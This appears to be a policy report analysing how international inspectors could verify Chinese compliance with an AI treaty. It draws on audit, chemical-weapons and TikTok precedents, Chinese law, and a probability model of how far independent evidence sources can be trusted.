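| What China controlled | Transfer of papers, arrangements for witnesses | Declarations, escorts, protection of confidential items | Which facilities were on the list | Visas, schedule, data, half of the team |
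| What inspectors got | Complete files of their choice, copies, interviews | Short visits to declared plants, some records and samples | Regular checks at a few sites | Site visits and mostly summarised data |
| Who was satisfied | The PCAOB, on access; the SEC's chair has doubts | The OPCW, on declared plants; not the United States | The IAEA, on selected facilities | Neither the WHO nor many governments |

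Nothing in the 2022 protocol was technically difficult, and the PCAOB had wanted the same access for more than a decade. The difference in 2022 was that about 200 Chinese companies, worth $1.3 trillion by the Congressional Research Service's estimate, could be removed from American exchanges by a fixed date. The PCAOB credits the law that created this threat. It has an interest in praising a law that strengthened its bargaining position, but the timing supports its explanation. The WHO had nothing to threaten China with when China rejected the second phase of its study.

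Inspections do not always require a threat. OPCW inspections have continued for decades without one, probably because every member accepts them and the inspectors want to see only a small part of each business. Membership also has commercial value, because the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members.

What inspectors might find also mattered. Evidence that the pandemic began in a state laboratory, or that officials hid early cases, would have embarrassed China's leaders internationally, whereas a bad audit embarrasses an accounting firm. China is similarly cautious about anything military, and none of the four arrangements gave foreigners routine access to a Chinese military site. But Beijing did release audit files on state-owned companies after long calling the files too sensitive, so its view of what is sensitive can change when secrecy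 becomes more damaging.

Private ownership did not block access in any of these cases. Accounting firms that had refused American demands for years produced complete files within weeks once their regulator approved, while the case where inspectors got the least access involved mainly state institutions. The firms had a strong reason to cooperate, since they would otherwise have lost their US-listed clients. An AI developer might have more to hide and gain less from cooperating.

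### How far the cases can guide an AI treaty

Four cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most. The audit agreement had a heavy penalty, a narrow subject and firms that wanted to comply, while the Wuhan mission had none of these, so any of the three could explain why the outcomes differed.

The cases also cannot show how often inspectors were deceived. The PCAOB, the OPCW and the IAEA all started from something that China or its companies had already disclosed, such as an audit report or a declared plant. A treaty on AI training would also have to deal with undeclared data centres and training runs. The challenge inspection, the one procedure designed for this kind of problem, has never been tried.

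The audit precedent depended on American leverage that might not exist for AI. Chinese companies wanted access to American stock exchanges, and the United States could withdraw it without China's consent. Access to advanced American chips might once have provided similar leverage, but Beijing has been telling state-funded data centres to remove foreign chips, and a developer that relies on Huawei's chips would lose less if it were cut off from Nvidia's. Beijing would also expect to inspect American laboratories in return, whereas in the audit dispute almost all the pressure came from the American side.

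Chinese AI companies have become more wary of American visitors as well. Razdan (2026) reports in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* that several of them declined to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress on a fact-finding trip to China in July 2026. The delegation arrived as Washington was accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. No agreement obliged the companies to meet the delegation, so their refusal does not show how they would treat inspectors whom Beijing had approved. The accounting firms had also kept the PCAOB out until their regulator told them to let it in.

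## Does power over companies make it easier for China to keep a treaty?

Power over companies would make an AI treaty easier for China to keep if its leaders wanted to keep it, but that power would not restrain the leaders themselves. Beijing could quickly make a private developer follow the rules and produce its records, much as Chinese accounting firms opened their files to American inspectors once their regulator approved.

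### The case that it helps

American developers could delay an inspection in ways that Chinese ones could not. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules for chemical weapons inspections in the US, *15 CFR Part 716*, the government needs a warrant if a plant's owner refuses to admit inspectors. An AI developer with good lawyers could contest a warrant for months, perhaps until a training run was over. A Chinese company may be able to sue after officials have punished it, but under the Administrative Litigation Law a lawsuit normally doesn't suspend the officials' actions.

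One decision by Party leaders could also bind every developer at once. In *Chinese Foreign Relations Law*, Cai (2017), a law professor at Xiamen University, quotes Deng Xiaoping's claim that when China's central leadership makes a decision, "it is promptly implemented without interference from any other quarters". Deng called this the greatest advantage of the socialist system. Cai thinks the description still largely applies. There are at most a few dozen developers, so officials could call all of them within a day.

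Some treaty designs also start from national control over companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that governments first require developers to give notice of large training runs and data centres to report how their chips are used. An international agency would then monitor the national systems. Companies that refused to cooperate could lose access to advanced chips. China's government could go further, since it also controls the land, electricity and permits that a large data centre needs.

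The Chemical Weapons Convention offers some evidence that China can implement a treaty quickly. China and the United States both ratified it on 25 April 1997. China had issued its main regulations in 1995, whereas Congress passed implementing legislation only in October 1998, and inspectors did not visit American commercial plants until 2000. China had received 710 inspections by March 2025, according to its foreign ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). No other member has as many industrial sites open to inspection, according to a 2021 industry ministry document.

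China has also stopped private companies from breaking a treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas banned under the Montreal Protocol because it destroys ozone, had been rising for several years. In 2019 another team traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, where some manufacturers were still using the gas to make foam. Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and closed illegal plants, and the region's emissions soon fell to roughly their earlier level. But Beijing acted only after foreigners had measured the gas in the air, and they could not detect a training run that way.

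### An imagined request for training logs

Suppose an AI treaty is in force and China has not changed its laws. The inspectorate wants the logs of a training run that a private developer carried out last month in a private data centre in Guizhou, in south-west China. The treaty copies the timetable for chemical inspections, which gives a host one hour to acknowledge a request, according to a summary from Japan's economy ministry. The later times are guesses, since nobody has tried this.

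At 9 a.m. on Monday, the request for the logs reaches the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which acknowledges it by 10. The ministry can't demand the logs itself, because none of the laws on compelled access gives diplomats that power.

By noon, officials have to choose an agency that can demand the data. Article 9 of the Cybersecurity Law, in CSET's translation, divides supervision among the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the telecoms regulator and the police, each within its own duties. The CAC could use Article 19 of the generative AI measures, but only if the training run produced a public chatbot. The Ministry of State Security could use Article 14 of the National Intelligence Law, but it would be an awkward choice for collecting files to give to foreigners. The police are the most likely option, and could use Article 35 of the Data Security Law if they treated a possible treaty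 breach as a threat to national security.

A senior police officer approves the demand by 4 p.m. By 6 p.m., officers have delivered it in Guizhou and at the developer's headquarters, since each site holds part of the records. Neither company can ask a judge to block the demand before complying. Overnight, engineers extract the files and explain them to the officers, as Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires. The police have copies by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, 24 hours after the request.

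Releasing the logs could take much longer. No law names one official who can clear them for a treaty inspectorate, so the logs might need both a secrecy ruling and an export assessment by the CAC. Article 47 of the Cybersecurity Law also forbids regulators from disclosing trade secrets they learn through their work. The ministries would probably ask the State Council or a Party commission to decide. The inspectorate might have the logs by Wednesday if the leaders told the ministries to cooperate, but it could otherwise wait more than two months.

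### Would China need implementing legislation?

China could probably answer a few requests without new legislation, as it did when it opened audit files in 2022, but regular inspections would need a firmer legal basis. The main laws on compelled access serve intelligence, criminal investigation and cybersecurity, and Article 32 of the Cybersecurity Law restricts how regulators reuse what they learn. The police could call one suspicious training run a threat to national security, but they could hardly use that reason to justify every routine check on a company that had done nothing wrong. These laws also don't require developers to keep training logs.

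China's constitution does not settle whether a treaty automatically becomes part of domestic law. *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People’s Republic of China* (NPC Standing Committee, 2023) requires the state to fulfil its treaties in good faith and take measures to implement them, but this puts no direct duty on companies. Article 35 does require everyone in China to comply with foreign ministry notices about sanctions that the UN Security Council has made binding. There is no equivalent for ordinary treaties, so China would need a domestic rule setting out what an AI developer must do.

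The industry ministry's 2018 rules on controlled chemicals show what such a rule might look like. Chemical companies above certain thresholds must give international inspectors the data they need, answer their questions promptly, let them see the areas their mandate covers and help them take samples. Companies that handle the more sensitive chemicals must keep records for at least three years and give at least 20 working days' notice before exceeding their declared plans. An AI version could require the same notice before a training run exceeded its declared computation. The penalties would need to be much larger, though, because a chemical company that refuses an inspection can be fined at most 30,000 yuan (about $4,400).

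A ministry rule like this one could not override the statutes that restrict what companies show foreigners, so the legislature would have to be involved. Under China's 1990 law on concluding treaties, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress must ratify any treaty that conflicts with existing Chinese law. China's State Council says that, under regulations from 2022, treaties that affect vital national interests go to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes them. The Party would therefore already have approved an AI treaty by the time the Standing Committee voted on it.

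**How fast could China legislate?** The Standing Committee usually meets about every two months. In 2026, it opened one session on 23 June (Xinhua, *Top legislature convenes standing committee session*, 2026) and held the next from 25 to 28 August, with ten bills on the agenda (NPC Observer, *NPCSC Session Watch*, 2026). It normally considers a bill at three sessions, but can pass it after two sessions, or even one, if members broadly agree. It first considered the latest Cybersecurity Law amendments in September 2025 and passed them in October. In 2020, it drafted and passed a national security law for Hong Kong in just over a month.

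The Standing Committee's legislative plan for 2026 allows an unscheduled bill if a Party decision requires one, including on national security. It also lets the committee authorise pilot schemes that depart from existing law. One such scheme has allowed Hong Kong lawyers to practise in nine mainland cities. The committee could similarly allow inspections at a few data centres for two or three years before changing the law permanently.

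Agreement among officials would probably take longer than the votes. The AI law that the government promised in 2023 has still not reached the legislature. Ministries that cannot agree on domestic AI rules might also disagree about what to show foreigners, unless the top leaders settled the matter.

Article 31 of the Foreign Relations Law bars China from implementing a treaty in a way that undermines its sovereignty, national security or public interests. An official could cite this article as a reason to refuse to release a training log. In *China's Foreign Relations Law*, Rudolf (2023) considers it the law's most worrying provision, because the terms are vague and Beijing's idea of what harms its interests may change.

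The United States has a similar escape clause in its 1998 law on chemical inspections, which lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A refusal under either country's law could still breach the treaty.

### Which agency would host the inspectors?

China has no obvious host for AI inspectors. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the US-China AI dialogue, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries: the organisations that know how to test advanced models are not the ones with power. In China, several research institutes can evaluate models, but no government body both specialises in the risks of frontier AI and has authority over all the ministries involved.

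| Possible host | Advantages | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Handles treaties and foreign delegations | Lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct other agencies |
| Ministry of Commerce | Held the first AI dialogue as part of trade talks; controls exports | Stronger agencies can step in on sensitive cases |
| CAC | Reviews public AI models; close to Party leaders | Focuses on online content and data, not chips |
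| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Hosts chemical inspectors; licenses data centres | Promotes the industry it would be inspecting |
| Police and Ministry of State Security | Strong powers to obtain data | Likely to see inspectors as a security risk |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans computing infrastructure; increasingly influential on AI | Not mainly a technical agency |

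The industry ministry looks like the best choice. Its chemical weapons office already handles declarations and inspections, with a joint meeting of ministries above it and local offices below. The ministry would need the CAC's knowledge of models, and probably a vice-premier to settle disputes. It would also need to work faster than the chemical system does. Trial rules from 2025 give provinces ten working days just to pass on the annual instructions for declarations, and a cluster of AI chips could finish a significant training run in that time.

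Beijing might object to the American equivalent, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because it also enforces the export controls on AI chips. BIS hosts and escorts chemical inspectors in the United States, according to its *Lessons learned from industry inspections*.

The agencies now talking to Washington could not guarantee access to companies on their own. The commerce ministry announced the first AI dialogue in September. Four days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China was willing to continue it, as reported in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Asia Society points out that neither ministry can make China's military, security, industrial and planning agencies work together.

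The Asia Society argues that Xi has deliberately divided responsibility for AI, which complicates the claim that one decision at the top would bind everyone. Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, has influence over the CAC through a Party commission, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees science and planning, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry. A dispute over inspectors might therefore have to go to Xi before there was a decision to follow. The armed forces also have their own chain of command, and the Cybersecurity Law makes the Central Military Commission responsible for protecting military networks. A civilian body hosting inspectors could open Alibaba's data centres to them, but not a military data centre.

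### What if Beijing orders a company to break the treaty?

A government that can order any developer to open its files can also order one to train a forbidden model in secret. The developer could not ask a court to cancel the order, and an engineer who told inspectors about it would risk prison. Similarly, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972, then built a huge secret programme to make them, partly inside supposedly civilian institutes, and nobody in the country could stop it.

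Political scientists have studied whether other countries have reason to believe a government that faces few constraints at home. In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon argued that a leader who publicly threatens another country in a crisis and then backs down may lose support at home. He called this penalty audience costs, and it makes threats more believable because bluffing is risky. Fearon suggested that democratic leaders face higher audience costs, since voters can remove them. The same reasoning would make a democracy's treaty promises more credible.

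Jessica Weeks replied in *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008) that many autocrats can also lose power for backing down. This requires a group at home that is able and willing to punish the leader, and foreigners must be able to see that it might. Senior officials in a one-party state can sometimes be that group. Weeks examined international disputes from 1946 to 1999 and found that other countries resisted threats from one-party states about as rarely as threats from democracies. They resisted threats from personal dictatorships, where nobody could easily remove the leader, more often.

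China was a one-party state in Weeks's data, but Xi has since become much harder to remove. The legislature abolished presidential term limits in 2018, and in 2022 he began a third term as Party leader with allies filling the Politburo Standing Committee. If his colleagues can no longer punish him, then by Weeks's argument his promises are less credible than his predecessors' were. Foreign governments also know little about what happens inside the Politburo, so they could not rely on a constraint there even if one existed.

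The evidence for audience costs is mixed. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser showed in 2012 that many of the disputes in the standard data contained no real threat. When they used a better list of threats, democracies had no clear advantage. In survey experiments in China, published by Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe in 2019, respondents disapproved more of inaction if the government had explicitly threatened force, which suggests that Chinese leaders face some audience costs. But respondents approved of vague threats that came to nothing.

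This research is also an imperfect guide to an AI treaty. Audience costs arise only if the public or the elite notice a broken promise and dislike it. A secret training run might go unnoticed, and even if people found out, many might approve of their government trying to get ahead of a rival. That could be as true in the United States as in China.

Research on alliances is somewhat closer to the question, because it is about treaties. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that non-democracies and major powers were more likely than other states to break their alliance commitments in wartime. By that measure, China has both risk factors, while the United States has only one, its status as a major power.

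The Sino-British Joint Declaration on Hong Kong is a more direct test of whether ratification binds Chinese leaders. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress normally ratifies treaties alone, but Cai notes that the full Congress ratified this one in 1985. In 2017 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the declaration a historical document that no longer had practical significance. Britain said in 2021 that China was in continuing breach of it, which Beijing denies. Approval by China's highest legislative body gave Britain no way to enforce the agreement inside China.

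US courts and Congress have not always stopped presidents from leaving treaties either. Donald Trump withdrew from a nuclear arms treaty with Russia in 2019 without a vote in Congress, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to stop Jimmy Carter from ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. China's 1990 treaty law is stricter on paper, because Article 19 requires the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining it, but the Party controls the legislature that would vote.

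American institutions are probably more useful against secret cheating than against open withdrawal. An American president who ordered a company to hide a training run would risk lawsuits, congressional investigations, leaks to the press and the next administration finding the records. None of these guarantees discovery, but China's leaders have much less reason to fear any of them.

Compelled access would therefore protect a treaty mainly against companies acting on their own, and only to the extent that Beijing knew what they and local officials were doing. It would do less to prevent violations by the state itself. Chinese companies have let in chemical weapons inspectors hundreds of times, yet in past assessments the United States accused the Chinese state of not declaring its full weapons programme, according to NTI's *China Chemical Overview*.

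China's leaders could also become less willing to comply while the treaty is in force. Xi is 73, and a successor would inherit the same power over companies without necessarily sharing his reasons for signing. Either leader could order companies to cheat as quickly as to comply, and foreign governments would get no warning from a court case or parliamentary debate.

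## Why might rivals doubt what a Chinese host shows them?

Suppose foreign inspectors spend a week at a Chinese AI developer and find no sign of an undeclared training run. Neither the developer's logs nor the cloud company that rents it chips has a record of one, and the developer's engineers say there wasn't one. The local electricity company reports normal demand, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) confirms that the developer's filings are in order. A rival government could still doubt the result, because the Chinese state has power over all five sources.

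Rivals can have this doubt without evidence that anyone lied. The five sources' agreement is good evidence if at least one of them would probably have contradicted the others had the developer hidden a run. But inspectors learn nothing from their agreement if all five would have given the same answers anyway.

In any country, separate sources can share the same error by accident. The developer and the cloud company might both copy their figures from the software that assigns jobs to chips, so a run missing from that software would be missing from both sets of records. In China, one authority might also have made the sources agree. The National Intelligence Law obliges the developer, its engineers and the cloud company to help intelligence agencies and keep that help secret. The CAC is a state body, and the state usually owns the electricity company too. Companies also have internal Party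 committees, which can be large. In 2022, ByteDance's had at least 138 members at its Beijing office, including senior managers, according to US government evidence quoted by the D.C. Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington.

None of the laws on compelled access says that officials may order a company to give foreigners false records. But the National Intelligence Law's duty of secrecy would make it easier for officials to get a company to withhold information than to forge records. Withholding might be enough, since a log that leaves out a run can mislead inspectors.

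Chinese ministries have different interests, and one might know something that another denies. But inspectors would deal with all of them through the same host, which could settle any disagreement before the visit.

### A worked example

Suppose a rival government initially sees a 20% chance that the developer has hidden a training run. Suppose also that each of the five sources would expose a hidden run half the time and would never raise a false alarm, and that all five report nothing wrong.

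Suppose that in 1,000 inspections like this one, 200 developers have hidden a run and 800 have hidden nothing. The 800 honest developers all get five clear results, so the rival needs to know how many of the 200 dishonest ones do too.

If each source catches or misses a run independently of the others, the number of dishonest developers who escape halves five times, from 200 to about 6. The chance that a developer with five clear results is hiding something is then about 0.8% (6 out of 806). If the five sources always catch or miss the same runs, they are worth no more than one source, so 100 dishonest developers escape and the chance is 11% (100 out of 900). If the host can suppress the results from all five, every dishonest developer escapes and the chance stays at 20%.

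The general formula is

remaining chance = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

where p is the starting chance of a hidden run and m is the chance that every source misses it.

| How the sources behave | Chance that all miss a hidden run | Remaining chance of a hidden run |
|---|---|---|
| Five sources, each catching or missing it separately | 1 in 32 | 0.8% |
| Five sources that move together | 1 in 2 | 11% |
| The same five, plus one independent source | 1 in 4 | 6% |
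| Five sources that the host can silence | Certain | 20% |

An independent source here is one that the inspected state cannot alter or suppress. Adding a sixth source that is independent and as good as the first five cuts the remaining chance from 11% to about 6%, while adding one whose results always match theirs would leave it at 11%.

The real situation is probably somewhere between these cases. Suppose the host has a 10% chance of being able to silence every source, and the sources otherwise work separately. If five sources report no hidden run, there is still a 3.1% chance that one exists. Five more such reports from sources under the same host would reduce this only to 2.5%, whereas one from a source the host can't silence would reduce it to 1.6%.

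All of these probabilities are invented, and the starting figure would be as much a political judgement as a technical one. A government that started at 50% would end at 3% if the sources were independent and 33% if they always agreed. Real sources would also raise false alarms. If each did so in 5% of inspections, an honest developer would face at least one in about 23% of them.

### Could a host really silence everyone?

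History suggests that misleading inspectors is difficult. In January 1991, British and American experts visited four Soviet biological institutes whose managers had prepared carefully to deceive them. At one, a technician told a British inspector that the laboratory had been working with smallpox. The Soviet government had at least as much power over its scientists as Beijing has over AI engineers, yet the visitors concluded that the country had an offensive biological weapons programme.

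American inspectors found serious faults in audit files in China, which suggests that the problems had not all been hidden. But Chinese officials would probably try much harder to hide a secret training run that they had ordered themselves.

If a developer cheated without the government's involvement, Beijing would have no reason to silence the cloud company or the regulator. The five sources are therefore much more reliable for detecting cheating by a company than by the government, so a rival would have to judge both how likely cheating was and who would be behind it.

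### The TikTok rulings

American courts have dealt with a similar problem in the case of TikTok, the video app then owned by ByteDance. In 2021 and 2022 ByteDance negotiated with the US government over an agreement to protect American users' data. Under its terms, a separate American subsidiary would have guarded the data, and the American software company Oracle would have inspected TikTok's source code, finishing its first review within 180 days. The government could have ordered a temporary shutdown in some circumstances.

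US officials rejected the proposal, partly because they predicted that the subsidiary's staff "would not resist demands to comply" even if they knew the pressure came from Beijing. This objection closely resembles the independence argument. The D.C. Circuit accepted the officials' view that the agreement would ultimately have relied on trusting ByteDance.

Oracle, by contrast, doesn't answer to Beijing, but the government doubted that even a company of its size could review the code adequately. It also thought that Beijing could exert influence through the app's commercial features in ways no code review would reveal. An independent source is of little use if it would rarely find anything. In the worked example, if a source that would expose a hidden run only one time in ten finds nothing, the remaining chance of such a run falls only from 11% to 10%.

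In April 2024 the US Congress passed a law that would ban TikTok unless it separated from its Chinese owner, ByteDance. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* on 17 January 2025, and no justice dissented. TikTok had argued that China was unlikely to demand Americans' data from it because China had better ways of getting such information. The court answered that Congress could reasonably expect otherwise, "even if China has not yet leveraged its relationship with ByteDance" to obtain the data.

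The public evidence in the TikTok case was mostly about what China could do. The Supreme Court relied on Chinese laws that let the state demand data, China's record of collecting data about Americans by other means, and ByteDance's control of the app. It did not consider the classified evidence. The government also had some evidence that data had reached ByteDance in China. Former employees said that staff shared American users' data on internal systems that ByteDance employees in China could access. A congressional committee had collected press reports that went further, including a claim that Chinese agents had inspected TikTok's internal platform, but the D.C. Circuit said its decision did not depend on those reports.

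The US government admitted that it had no specific intelligence showing that China had made TikTok manipulate what Americans saw, but suggested that this might only reflect its limited ability to monitor the app. That is a fair point, because a search that would probably miss manipulation does little to rule it out, but it doesn't show that any took place. The government's information that ByteDance and TikTok had censored content outside China at Beijing's request was a better argument.

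The courts described Chinese law rather loosely. The D.C. Circuit wrote that the Cybersecurity Law requires companies to give the state full access to their data, but the duty in the law is narrower, to provide technical support for national security and criminal investigations. The Supreme Court took much of its account from a congressional report. More careful readings might not have changed the result, because other Chinese laws let agencies demand data and the judges deferred heavily to Congress and the executive on national security.

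### The Irish decision and Anthropic's ban

The Data Protection Commission (2025), the Irish regulator that supervises TikTok in the European Union, had firmer evidence of access. On 2 May 2025 it announced a €530 million fine, mostly because TikTok staff in China had remotely accessed European users' data without adequate protection. TikTok didn't dispute the access. But the regulator found only "potential access" by the Chinese authorities, not that they had obtained any of the data.

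TikTok acknowledged in its own legal assessment that parts of Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law, fell short of European standards. It argued that this didn't matter because the data was stored in Singapore and the United States, and Chinese authorities could not lawfully compel anyone to provide data stored abroad. The Data Protection Commission replied that when employees in China opened the data remotely, computers in China processed it, according to the regulator's summary of its decision (2025).

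The inquiry is also a real example of sources that were not independent. It began in September 2021, and TikTok consistently told the regulator that it stored no European users' data in China. In April 2025 TikTok admitted that this was wrong, having discovered in February that some of the data had been on Chinese servers. The regulator had heard the same answer for more than three years, but always from the company. The regulator opened a second inquiry in July 2025.

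TikTok reported the mistake itself, and nothing the regulator has published shows that the company lied. The case is therefore better evidence of the danger of relying on one company's account than of Chinese state interference. It also shows that a company with a Chinese parent will sometimes disclose something that damages its own position.

In June 2026 the Irish High Court upheld the findings that TikTok had broken the law. It ruled that the regulator did not need to study Chinese law itself. A company that wants to send data abroad has to show that the data will be safe, so a serious gap in its assessment is enough for a breach. But according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026), the court also found that the regulator had wrongly refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why TikTok's new privacy measures made no difference.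 The regulator therefore had to reconsider its orders, including its ban on transfers to China, and was doing so by the end of June, as reported in The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

Anthropic, an American AI developer, has used similar reasoning to choose its customers. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (4 September 2025) barred companies under Chinese control from using Anthropic's services, wherever those companies operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in China. Anthropic argued that the law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they would struggle to resist regardless of their employees' preferences.

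Anthropic did not cite a case in which the Chinese state had obtained anything through one of Anthropic's customers. The company also had a commercial motive, since it warned in the same announcement that Chinese-controlled companies could use its models to improve their own and compete with American developers. The policy is good evidence of how an American developer thinks about Chinese companies, but it adds little to what outsiders know about how the Chinese state behaves.

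| Decision | Legal exposure to the Chinese state | Access by company staff in China | Access by the Chinese state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, January 2025 | Central to the ruling | Some evidence | Not shown for American users' data |
| Data Protection Commission, May 2025 | Acknowledged in TikTok's own assessment | Established | "Potential" only |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Central to the policy | No case cited | No case cited |

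These institutions could all act without estimating how likely China was to use its powers. The Supreme Court asked whether Congress had drawn a reasonable inference, the Irish regulator asked whether TikTok had proved that its data was safe, and Anthropic could refuse customers if it thought the risk was too high. Each could also respond by cutting the connection with China. A government checking an AI treaty could not separate a Chinese developer from China, so it would have to decide how much to trust Chinese evidence or give up the agreement.

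### Secret orders in the United States

One reply is that Washington can also compel companies in secret. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let American intelligence agencies compel communications and cloud providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026. But a special surveillance court had reportedly approved another year of collection in March, and directives companies had already received remained in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). By 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to restore the section through the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

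The surveillance court's orders are classified, and the government usually publishes redacted versions only months later, if at all. A provider can challenge a directive before the court, but it faces fines of at least $250,000 a day if it ignores a valid one, according to the Brennan Center, an American legal policy institute. Yahoo lost a challenge in 2008, and the public did not learn which company had brought it until 2013. A Chinese inspector could fairly say that a court challenge provides little reassurance while it is secret.

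Section 702 covers foreigners' messages rather than a developer's own training logs, so it is not a close equivalent of the Chinese powers that matter for a treaty. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 is more relevant. It required the company to deny all foreign nationals, including those in the United States, access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone.

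The Commerce Department published neither the order nor its reasons. It probably used its power to "inform" a company by private letter that it needs an export licence, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The department has often sent such letters to companies that export chip technology to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the order to Anthropic "a secret letter issued without warning".

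Anthropic announced the secret order on the day it arrived and publicly played down the security problem behind it. Bloomberg published the letter four days later. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

This case shows that an American developer can publicly disagree with a national security order. It is weaker evidence that the United States could not hide a training run, because customers would have noticed the loss of two major models even if Anthropic had said nothing. A developer that secretly trained a model for the US government might also not want to reveal it.

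Beijing also has doubts about American AI. According to MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, Chinese authorities have told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that they said allowed American surveillance. MacCarthy thinks the June order revealed a "kill switch" that will make other countries more reluctant to depend on American AI.

The comparison shows that an AI treaty would need outside checks in both countries, but it doesn't make the Chinese sources any more reliable. American companies, courts and journalists are more likely to contradict their government than Chinese ones are, and even a difference of degree can matter. If there were a 10% chance that Washington could silence all five sources and a 50% chance that Beijing could, clear results would leave a 3% chance of a hidden run in the United States and an 11% chance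 in China. Nobody knows the real figures, but putting either at zero would be hard to justify.

### Every host manages visits

China could also point out that all governments control what inspectors see. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any host provide escorts and protect confidential equipment, and an American AI developer would want to keep foreign inspectors away from its model weights and research plans. Inspectors would meet escorts and locked doors even at sites that comply with the treaty, so neither is good evidence of cheating.

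But even innocent restrictions make a hidden run easier to miss. Suppose they halve each source's chance of exposing one, from 50% to 25%. If five independent sources then honestly reported finding nothing, the chance of a hidden run would be 5.6%, compared with 0.8% without the restrictions.

This reply removes much of the suspicion that comes from the existence of controls, but how a host uses them still matters. The American audit inspectors could add files to their review after their visit began, so they were much more likely to find something unexpected than the experts in Wuhan, who received mostly summaries.

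### Chinese objections to the foreign reading

Chinese officials and scholars say foreigners misunderstand the National Intelligence Law. Gu Bin, a legal scholar at Beijing Foreign Studies University, argued in the Financial Times that Article 7 "does not authorize pre-emptive spying" and that intelligence work must be defensive. The Diplomat's *The Real Danger of China's National Intelligence Law* treats this as an admission that Chinese citizens must spy on one another. That reading goes well beyond what Gu wrote, since people can support intelligence work without spying on anyone.

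China's foreign ministry has called bans on Chinese companies unfair and unsupported by evidence, according to *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired*, a 2024 opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Huawei offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with countries that had banned its equipment, and TikTok has repeatedly said it does not share user data with the Chinese government.

Chinese scholars and companies are not free to contradict the Party, so it is reasonable to dismiss factual assurances that outsiders cannot check, such as TikTok's. That matters less for Gu's legal argument, because anyone can compare Gu's interpretation with the text of the law. The foreign ministry also has a point about evidence, because the American and Irish cases showed little about actual access by the Chinese state.

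Even if Gu is right, his interpretation does little to reassure a treaty inspectorate, because watching foreign inspectors inside China and telling a company's staff what to withhold from them would both count as defensive work. His argument is more useful to a Chinese company selling phones in Europe than to one whose data centre is being inspected in China.

A promise from Beijing not to use its powers against a treaty would help a little more, because breaking it would harm China's relations with other countries. But inspectors would still need a way to check whether Beijing had kept the promise.

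### Doubt that no evidence could remove

The most serious reply is that a rival may have decided before the inspection not to trust the host. The Cipher Brief article argues that the only prudent policy is to treat all Chinese citizens and companies as potential intelligence collectors. It adds that repealing the intelligence law would mean little, because the Party puts itself above the law. On that view, neither changes to Chinese law nor assurances from Chinese companies would reduce the suspicion.

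In the worked example, this amounts to assuming that the host can always silence every source. The rival's estimate stays at 20%, however many data centres China opens to inspectors. An honest China would then bear the burden of inspections, including the risk that foreigners learned its secrets, and get nothing in return. It would have good reason to refuse, and the rival would probably take the refusal as a sign of guilt.

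A government may want its inspectors to report a violation even if they see no sign of one. In December 1991, Soviet officials visited American biological sites in return for visits to their own institutes. One of the officials, Ken Alibek, later recalled that he saw no sign of a weapons programme, but that officials in Moscow wanted the report to say there was one.

This objection refutes the claim that Chinese evidence is worthless, but rivals still have good reasons to give less weight to sources the host controls. A rival with those doubts is still open to persuasion if it can say beforehand what results would lower its estimate of the likelihood that China is cheating, and which sources it would believe. If it can't name any, more inspections would be pointless.

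A treaty could require governments to answer that question before the first inspection and to explain afterwards why they had rejected any evidence. The Irish High Court took a similar approach in TikTok's case. The company still had to prove that its data was safe, but the regulator had to consider the company's evidence.

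## Which inspection arrangements would not rest on trusting the host?

Foreign governments could find China's largest data centres by satellite without Beijing's permission, but satellites can't show what the chips inside are computing. To check a training run, inspectors would need access that only the host state can arrange. Several research groups have designed ways to provide that access while giving the host fewer chances to alter the evidence.

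*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose consent they need. Five need no consent from the inspected state: satellite and aerial imaging, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, which the state has to permit. The last two depend on chips that report their own location or use. Including whistleblowers is probably too optimistic for China, where an engineer who contacted a foreign government could face prosecution for espionage.

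### Satellites, electricity and chip sales

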